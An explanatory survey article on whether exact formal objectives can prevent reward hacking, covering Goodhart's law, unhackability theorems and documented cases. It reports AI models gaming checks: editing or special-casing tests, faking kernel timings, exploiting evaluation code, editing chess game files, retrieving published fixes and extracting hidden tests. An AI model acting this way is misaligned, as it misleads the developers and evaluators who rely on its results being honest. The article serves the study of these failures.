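# Can formally specified objectives avoid reward hacking and specification gaming?

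## What is a formal objective, and what does it mean to game one?

Specification gaming and reward hacking both refer to an AI system scoring well on the objective its designers gave it while doing badly at what they wanted. The objective usually has a loophole, and the obvious remedy is to write a better one, stated so exactly in mathematics, logic or the terms of physics that an optimiser finds nothing to exploit.

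The *intended goal* is what the designers want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *formal objective* is a goal stated exactly in mathematics, logic or code, so that every outcome it covers has a definite value or verdict.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard setup in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner and decision-maker is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a single number, called the *reward*. Strictly, a state includes everything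 about the past that affects the future.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines a *policy* as the rule an agent uses to select its actions. For each state, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Because the policy and the environment both involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Its *expected return* is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. Training searches for policies with a high expected return.

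The reward has to express the whole goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If they also reward it for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

This set-up rests on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which the claim holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, as a consequence, a reward function can only encode goals without incomparable or incommensurable parts. Any two outcomes must rank as better, worse or equal, and every good must trade against every other at some rate. For example, a reward function cannot encode the goal of someone who wants a clean room and an undisturbed desk but has no rate at which they would trade one for the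 other.

### Gaming, hacking and tampering

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour "that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. They use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward.

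When designers cannot compute the intended goal, they have the system optimise a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for it. Reward hacking is raising the proxy in a way that lowers the intended goal or does nothing for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this mathematically as a relation between two reward functions, which holds, roughly, when a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, uses the term more loosely to mean exploiting a loophole instead of solving the task. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. In this looser sense, reward hacking and specification gaming mean nearly the same thing, and many authors use the terms interchangeably.

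*Reward tampering* is a narrower term for changing the process that produces the reward, or the inputs to that process, instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explicitly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function from the term. Yet the 2020 DeepMind post, signed by three of the four people on the 2021 paper, lists tampering among the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the border imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever the state records its effects.

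*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) probably uses the term "reward hacking" most loosely. It lists specification gaming, reward tampering and even "goal misgeneralization" as synonyms or close relatives. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Including it hides a distinction that matters here, because a better-written objective might remove a loophole, but it is much less clear why it would fix a fault that arose when the objective was already correct.

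### Three gaps, and a robot that cleans

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example, and a variant of it helps distinguish the places where things go wrong. The designers' intended goal is a clean room. The formal objective they write down is "the least dust on the floor". The robot cannot directly measure the dust on the floor, so its reward depends on the dust visible to a camera. This is the *measured reward*, the number a system receives, computed from sensors, tests, a checker or human ratings.

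Suppose the robot moves the dust from the floor to the table. The floor is spotless, the camera reading is accurate, and the robot has fully met the formal objective, but the room is as dirty as before. This difference between the intended goal and the formal objective is the *specification gap*, and even perfect instruments would not close it. Omissions also create this gap. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so a robot may knock over a vase if that makes the cleaning slightly faster.

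Suppose instead that the robot covers the lens. The dust is still there, so the robot fails even by the formal objective, but the measured reward is as high as it can be. This difference between the formal objective and the measured reward is the *measurement gap*. Covering the lens is also tampering, because it corrupts the input to the reward. Sweeping the dust under a rug is harder to classify. The rug hides the dust from the camera, as covering the lens does, but the robot has only moved things around the room, which is its job.

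Now suppose the robot has a perfect camera and a complete objective, but the dust always lay around the bin during training. A robot that heads for the bin gets exactly the same reward as one that heads for the dust, so training favors neither. If the dust is then moved to the window, the bin-seeking robot still drives to the bin. The *learning gap* is this difference between the reward used in training and what the trained system pursues.

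The learning gap has been observed in experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal, for instance by competently avoiding obstacles on the way to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues examined an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared its environment with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its rewards.

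A second experiment in the same paper isolates the cause better. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields, which earned nothing in themselves. Agents that had trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always about, went on collecting shields at the expense of apples in 200-step episodes, after the monsters were gone. Agents that had trained on 100-step episodes did not. The reward was the same in both cases; only the variety of situations differed. (By "goal" Shah and colleagues mean only that the behaviour fits the pursuit of some task. They do not claim that the network contains a representation of it.)

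Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents in a similar way: the designer writes the wrong formal objective, has the right one but cannot feasibly evaluate it often, or has the right one but trains the system on poor data. Wang and colleagues use a single "proxy gap", Δ = r\* − r̃, where r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward used in training. This formula combines the specification and measurement gaps and has no term for the learning gap, which is hard to reconcile with their inclusion of goal misgeneralization in the family.

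### Goodhart's law

A loophole in a specification does little harm until something searches for it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unwanted solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intent. The general principle predates the field. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

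Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors in the proxy's favour.
- *Extremal*: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the designers' own intervention breaks the causal link that made the proxy informative.
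- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, causes the proxy to fail.

A cleaning example from Amodei and colleagues fits the causal variant. In an ordinary office, success at cleaning correlates with the amount of bleach used, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

The regressional variant has the simplest mathematics. The proxy is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then when M is four units above its average, G is on average only two units above its own. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treats this variant as the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the reading in advance. It finds the extremal variant harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp. These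 positions are compatible because discounting corrects the expected value of G but does not remove the error in the measure.

In this example too, a higher reading still means a better result on average, but the improvement is smaller than the reading indicates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal and *strong* when it does harm. They prove that which of these occurs depends on how often the goal and the measure differ by a very large amount.

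In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, M is a well-defined function from states of the world to numbers, and none of the four mechanisms depends on vagueness in M.

### What exactness would have to add

Every reward function written in code is already formal, because a computer cannot run a vague one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows that being formal does little to prevent gaming. The gridworld has 25 cells, with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy is the number of cells that are either empty or covered by a rug, and the true reward is the number of times the agent drops dirt in the bin. Both definitions are unambiguous and fit on one line.

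Osei trained an agent on the proxy, and it ended with a score of 23 out of 24 but delivered nothing. Hand-written policies give a cleaner comparison. Across 20 random layouts, an honest cleaner averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 deliveries, while a policy that only covered dirt scored 24.0 and delivered none. The environment allows two different kinds of exploit. The agent can cover dirt with a rug, where the sensor misses it. It can also pick up dirt and never deliver it, in which case the sensor correctly registers that the dirt has left the floor, but the job is not done.

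This is one toy world, and the trained agent had a single layout. The preprint's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since it says the agent gained two over a starting count that must be 20, which makes 22, not 23. Both tallies show zero deliveries.

So anyone who expects a formal objective to prevent reward hacking has to mean something stronger than "formal". There are at least three things they might mean.

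They might mean that the objective is defined over the world rather than the sensor readings, so that the robot's reward depends on the dust on the floor, whatever the camera shows. Covering the lens would then gain the robot nothing, so this version of the hope addresses the measurement gap. But something still has to compute the reward. Sutton and Barto's framework assumes that the agent cannot arbitrarily change this computation, whereas Krakovna and colleagues observe that any specification exists physically, on a computer or in somebody's head, and that an agent in the real world might alter it.

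Or they might mean that a proof certifies that the system meets the objective. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies the guarantee that the system meets the specification. A related tool is the *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Its small trusted core is called the *kernel*.

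A proof about what the robot will do holds however the robot learned to do it, so this version could in principle deal with the learning gap. But the proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A *vacuous specification* is so weak, or has such contradictory conditions, that a system can meet it without doing anything useful. "Whenever the room is both empty and occupied, the floor is clean" is true of a robot that never leaves its charger. Wang and colleagues make a milder form of this criticism of training with automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code. Rewards from these checkers are narrow because they credit a correct final answer however the model reached it, although many people assume that such rewards resist hacking.

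The most ambitious version aims to close the specification gap by removing the human author. If the objective followed from a principle that nobody chose, such as a physical law, nobody could have worded it badly or left out a clause. But no law of physics contains a term for a clean room, so supporters of this version have to explain why an objective derived this way would match anything people want.

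## What do the documented cases of specification gaming show?

Researchers wanted an agent to finish a speedboat race in the computer game CoastRunners as quickly as possible, and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent drove in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. In another experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm raised the bottom face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

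Both cases appear in a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues that presented their collection of specification gaming examples. Both agents exploited the specification gap, in which the software computes the reward correctly but the reward is the wrong one. A better objective would have closed both loopholes. The green blocks gave a *shaping reward*, which is a reward for progress toward the goal. Shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are potential-based, meaning that designers give each state a fixed value and reward the agent by the change in value from one state to the next. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started then gets no net shaping reward.

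Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller objective for the Lego task would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. The need for the block to be the right way up seems obvious now mostly because a robot arm has turned one over.

In a third case from the post, a simulated hand exploited the measurement gap. Human judges watched the hand through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. The goal was clear enough, and rewording it would not have helped because the judges could see only the camera image.

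### What a list of cases leaves out

The collection held around 60 examples in 2020. Krakovna and colleagues had compiled it by merging several existing lists and adding cases that other researchers sent in. It therefore includes only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. The list cannot show how often gaming happens, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing went wrong.

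What counts as specification gaming is also a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised human Go experts, and they concede that there is no objective way to separate bad surprises from good ones.

A longer list would not fix this. Terminal-Wrench, a recent dataset of AI agents working at a computer's command line, contains 3,632 recorded exploits. But *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) explains that the dataset's makers obtained them by adding a passage to the prompt that encouraged the agent to hack. Such a dataset is useful for training detectors, but it doesn't show how often agents hack without encouragement.

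### Exact objectives with faulty tests

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", which used a language model to turn ordinary machine-learning code into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The objective was very precise. A kernel should produce the same output as the original code in less time. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders failed to verify them. *Hackster.io*'s report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check.

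This is a measurement gap. The definitions of speed and correctness were fine, but the program that applied them had a flaw, so sharper definitions would not have helped. Sakana repaired the program, but claimed only that this removed "many" of the loopholes.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes a similar case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 was given the task of writing a fast kernel. It wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the result looked correct and almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

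Chess also has exact rules. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a 2025 Palisade Research study in which reasoning models that were losing to a strong chess program often edited the game's files instead of playing on. No more precise version of "win by the rules of chess" would have prevented this. The models changed the record of the game, which is reward tampering in the broad sense, and the remedy is to prevent them from editing that record.

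The CoastRunners boat was learning from the reward it exploited, whereas the language models in METR's tests receive no reward. METR takes their cheating as evidence of a habit acquired earlier, in training environments that presumably resemble the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that is consistent with this. When human instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded as training went on.

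When a model pursues high scores but its developers wanted working code, the cause could be a learning gap or a measurement gap. If its training rewarded passing tests by any means, the model learned exactly what was rewarded, and the original fault was a measurement gap in the training reward. It is hard to tell from outside the laboratories which happened.

### Tests that contradict the task

Most evaluations leave some doubt about whether a high score came from honest work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this doubt in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They had a language model alter the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), so that the tests contradicted the written task.

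The researchers altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a function that should return 2 for some input has to return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that a program could pass with the original correct repair or with no repair. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. The researchers told them to put the written task first and not to change the tests, so any pass meant the agent had violated the task.

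GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. A few programs counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answer accordingly, which can satisfy two contradictory tests.

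The researchers created this measurement gap on purpose. It did not result from inexactness, because the written task already determined the right answer. Making the test files read-only stopped the agents from editing them but left the other methods open. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

These percentages don't show how often agents cheat in everyday use, because the agents in these tests could pass only by cheating. When agents could instead stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

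Some evidence suggests that careless specifications make gaming worse. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of programming problems, contains nine whose tests do not match their wording. Some tests accept only one of several valid answers, and others require an answer that the problem statement forbids, such as a zero where only positive integers are allowed. Models gamed these problems much more often than the rest. Clear statements with matching tests would have removed this pressure to game, so precision helps here. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of impossible tests, since an honest program is likely to fail these tests however well its author understands the problem.

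### Correct answers by the wrong route

Gaming can produce good output. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved from a known solution. Cursor found that most of this gaming used the public web and the projects' own version histories, where the real repair was often available.

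A copied repair fixes the bug, so it correctly passes the tests. But the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can work out the repair itself, so this is a specification gap. A more exact objective could be "fix the bug without consulting the published fix", but a test that inspects only the finished code can't check that condition. Wang and colleagues criticise automatic checkers for this narrowness. The more exact objective therefore replaces the specification gap with a measurement gap, which Cursor dealt with by restricting access to the places where the answers were.

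Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed the jump, so the staff suspected a reward hack and found one.

### How often does it happen?

Rates of specification gaming differ widely between sets of tasks, even for one model. METR found that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, gaming was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because RE-Bench showed the model the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

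Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who exploited a task in a comparable way. METR adds that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

The most recent figures come from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network without leaving the permitted area or breaking the task's rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

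Measured rates of gaming depend partly on the detection method. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, because the model it used as a monitor may have missed some attempts. METR had earlier tried two detection methods on the same runs and found that each caught cases the other missed. Asking the model cannot replace detection, because the models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Belenky and colleagues report that, on Terminal-Wrench, an AI judge caught 62% of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it could see only the actions, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases.

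Someone also has to decide which behavior counts as reward hacking. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, with some hesitation.

If vague instructions were the main cause, clearer ones should help, but the evidence is confusing. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts on one RE-Bench task. According to the table Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The increase to 95% is a difference of only three runs, so it may well be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. A one-week replication published by BlueDot also found that clearer instructions made no difference, with all ten runs gaming the task. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification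 cut this to three in ten.

Zhong and colleagues found a much larger effect. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt. Their strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain the fault if the tests were wrong, whereas METR's prompts mostly told it what to avoid. That might account for the difference. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, however, a similar change of prompt only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

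### One model, three scores

Gaming also makes measurements of a model's capability less reliable. METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure.

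In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

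| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Each treatment depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Even discarding them assumes that the model cheated on tasks much like the others. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time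 work.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. The time horizon has an exact definition, but METR lacked a reliable way to tell whether the model had done each task.

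### Do more capable models game more?

Several results suggest that more capable models game specifications more often. Zhong and colleagues found that rates were generally higher in more capable models, and GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, had one of the highest. Rogero reports that Cursor saw the same tendency, except among OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model, set the record for gaming on METR's tests.

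However, Rogero cites *SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks, on which more capable models gamed less. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, the newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal alongside its raw capability.

The difficulty of the tests may explain part of this conflict. Rogero reports a finding by Kunvar Thaman that models which behave well on standard tasks may start gaming again on harder versions. A stronger model can do more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so it cheats less often even if it is just as willing to cheat. ImpossibleBench removes this effect because no model can pass it honestly, which might be why it shows a rise in cheating. This is a guess, and the exception for Claude does not fit it neatly.

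There is stronger evidence that gaming is becoming more sophisticated. The boat in the older cases found its loophole by trial and error, while GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately searched for hidden tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

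AISI points out that gaming at a constant rate could still do more damage as models improve, because the methods would be harder to detect. A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. In 2025, o3's output still described its exploits openly, which made them easy to find. METR warned then that if such blatant cases disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder, because training a model against a monitor can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor does not catch.

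## Can a proxy be proved safe to optimise?

A designer who worries about undiscovered loopholes might try to prove in advance that a proxy has none. Skalse and colleagues worked out what such a proof would have to establish. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

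J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy return and lower the true return, whatever path training takes. A change that raises the proxy return may still leave the true return unchanged.

Some unhackable pairs are of little use. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so it never conflicts with another reward, but it can't guide learning. Two *equivalent* rewards rank all policies in the same order, so optimising one is as good as optimising the other. Designers would like a proxy between these extremes, simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimise.

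Such proxies exist in small cases. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it gives nothing for the kitchen.

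That holds as long as the robot always cleans a fixed list of rooms, but it fails if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and has a true return of 2. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, and nothing otherwise, averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true return. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy from 1 to 1.2 while the true return falls from 2 to 1.2.

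### Three actions and a coin flip

Randomising makes such a difference because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a state s and an action a, count the times that the policy takes a in s, give a visit at step t the weight γᵗ, and average over all possible runs. The result is the *discounted visit count*, F(s, a). Each visit earns R(s, a), so the expected return is

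J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. It works like a shopping bill, with rewards as the prices and visit counts as the quantities. The policy determines only the quantities.

In a single choice between three actions, A, B and C, the visit counts are the probabilities of choosing each action. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0.

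| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rewards rank A above B and B above C, so the pair is unhackable if the agent must pick one action with certainty. But if the agent switches from always choosing B to flipping a coin between A and C, the proxy return rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the true return falls from 0.8 to 0.5. When an agent can randomise, the spacing between rewards matters as well as their order, and this proxy puts B close to C when B's true reward is close to A's.

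### The theorem, and a picture of the proof

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this example. It concerns sets of policies that contain an *open set*, which means, roughly, that somewhere in the set one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving it. The set of all policies qualifies. On any such set, Skalse and colleagues prove, "any pair of reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial" must be equivalent. (The paper's abstract has a shorter version, in which one of the two rewards has to be constant. That leaves out the equivalent pairs. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no ranking.)

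The proof is easiest to see with the three actions, where each policy is a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. Moving straight towards a corner raises the probability of that action. Return is linear in these probabilities, so policies with the same true return lie on a straight line, as do policies with the same proxy return.

Each policy inside the triangle lies on two lines, one of equal proxy return and one of equal true return. If the lines cross, they divide the surrounding area into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at the crossing point and the true return is lower. Any open set around the point includes some policies in that wedge, so the pair is hackable. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the two lines coincide. The lines of equal return for one reward are all parallel, so if the two rewards' lines coincide at one point, they coincide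 everywhere. The two rewards must then rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders. Opposite orders are hackable, so the rewards must be equivalent for the pair to be unhackable.

In larger environments the lines become hyperplanes, flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them. The proof also needs an extra step, because visit counts now depend on the policy in a complicated way. Skalse and colleagues show that different policies in an open set have different visit counts, and that small changes to the policy can move the counts in every possible direction. The argument about wedges then works as before.

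The theorem applies even if we consider only the good policies a competent learner would reach, because the policies whose proxy return is within some small margin of the best also contain an open set. In the example, choosing A 90% of the time and B otherwise has a proxy return of 0.92 and a true return of 0.98. Choosing A 95% of the time and C otherwise scores 0.95 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, even though both policies are close to optimal. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem either, because they also contain an open set.

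### Finite sets of policies

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. The corrected Theorem 2 states that if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, then for any reward function R₁ there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in the theorem's original statement while proving a parallel theorem about errors in world models.

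The original version required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, which is too weak. If the set contains exactly two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or conflict. The same is true for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a line.

The proof continuously changes R₁ into its negative, which reverses every ranking, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, and R₂ is the reward at the first tie. In the three-action example, lowering B's reward from 0.8 to 0 makes B tie with C but reverses no rankings, so a proxy that assigns 1, 0 and 0 to A, B and C is safe for an agent that never randomises.

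This proves that safe proxies exist, but it gives little help in finding one, because the construction starts from the true reward. It also covers fewer real systems than one might expect. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, but learning systems commonly explore at random during training, and a language model that samples its words still has a randomised policy after training.

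### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 does not rule out writing down a formal objective that is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent objectives can look different. The potential-based shaping rewards that would have fixed the boat race change the numbers at every step but keep the policies in the same order. However, the theorem does rule out a margin of error. If the proxy in the example gave B a reward of 0.79 instead of 0.8, the pair would still be hackable. Choosing A with probability 79.5% and C otherwise would score 0.795 on both rewards, which is better than B on the proxy but worse than B on the true reward.

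The true return falls by only 0.005 in that case, but the definition treats this the same as a disastrous fall. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition is also symmetric. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because some conceivable policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

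The theorem also covers every pair of policies, but a designer may care mostly about the best one. In the three-action example, always choosing A is optimal under both the proxy and the true reward, so an agent that fully optimised the proxy would do exactly what the designer wanted. A learner that started at B could move to the coin flip, but it would probably shift towards A instead.

A designer can make any policy optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to actions the policy might take and −1 to every other action. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the system should do in every state.

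Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing a pair is hackable does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They propose comparing the policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. If leaving the agent switched off has the same result as C in the three-action example, then even the coin flip is a clear improvement on having no agent.

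Making an objective exact does not prevent reward hacking, since both rewards in the example are exact and still hackable. Equivalence to the intended goal would help, but nobody can prove it when the goal has no mathematical definition. The theorem most strongly challenges the idea that a narrow objective is safe because it is simple and precise. Skalse and colleagues treat a reward for a narrow task as a proxy for people's broader values, and infer that the pair will always be hackable. They recommend limiting the available policies or the optimisation instead, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

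The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that a reward function can express the true goal. Someone who thinks a clean room and an undisturbed desk are incommensurable will not accept the second assumption.

### Objectives that leave things out

Whether a proxy is hackable does not determine where an optimiser will end up. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied where it ends up when the objective omits some of what people care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth restates their theorems and argues that they rest on the wrong condition.

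In the model, a state of the world is a list of n numbers, called *features*, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lower bound. True utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function limits which states are feasible. All three functions are continuous, and each increases strictly with every feature it depends on. The optimiser moves through feasible states towards one that maximises the proxy.

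If the optimiser converges on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its lower bound, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

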